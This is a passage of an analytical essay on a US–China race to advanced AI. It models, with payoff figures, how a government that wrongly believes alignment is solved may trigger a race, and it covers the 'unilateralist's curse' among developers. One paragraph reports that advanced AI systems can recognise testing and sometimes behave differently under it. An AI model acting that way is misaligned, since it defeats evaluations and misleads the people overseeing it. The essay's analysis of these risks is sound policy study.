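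Katzke and Futerman don't examine this case, because their argument assumes the dangers make both states prefer restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries assess the risks in the same way, and mention differing perceptions as a limitation. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the harm from losing control to future work. The omission is serious when applying these models to the United States and China, because the two countries may learn about alignment at different times and have reasons to hide what they learn.

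### When a government wrongly believes it has solved alignment

A government acts on the danger it perceives, which may differ from the real danger. If both states think that alignment is solved when the true risks are still 6 and 12 percent, they act on the payoffs in the left-hand column of the table and race. Each expects a payoff of 0, but its true expected payoff is −12.

One government that mistakenly sees no danger is enough to start a race. Its better-informed rival will race too if a mutual race is worth −12 to it and holding back is worth −15.4. If the true risk of losing control is instead 30 percent when one state races and 50 percent when both do, the informed state holds back. Its expected payoff is then −37, worse than the mistaken state's −23.

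A government could prefer to race without being certain that alignment is solved. Suppose it knows that racing alone carries a 30 percent risk if alignment is unsolved and none if it is solved. Once it is more than about 82 percent confident that alignment is solved, the average risk falls below 5.5 percent and racing alone looks better than restraint, even though the chance of failure could still be nearly one in five.

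Mistakes of this kind are quite likely, because an AI can pass tests without having the aims its developers wanted. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they can. An aligned system might also become misaligned later, particularly if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success would make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence.

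The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly judge its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse." When several parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If five laboratories each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly declaring their AI safe, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would do so. Competition would increase the risk, because a laboratory or government that wanted to race would be eager to believe its AI was safe.

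Doubt about whether alignment has been solved could preserve a shared interest even after an apparent breakthrough. Each state would want the other's claims of success tested as rigorously as possible, and each could gain from revealing a flaw in a method both were using. But a warning from a rival would be hard to trust. If Chinese scientists reported that an American system only appeared to be aligned, officials in Washington would have to decide whether Beijing was trying to prevent a catastrophe or to gain a few months on the United States.
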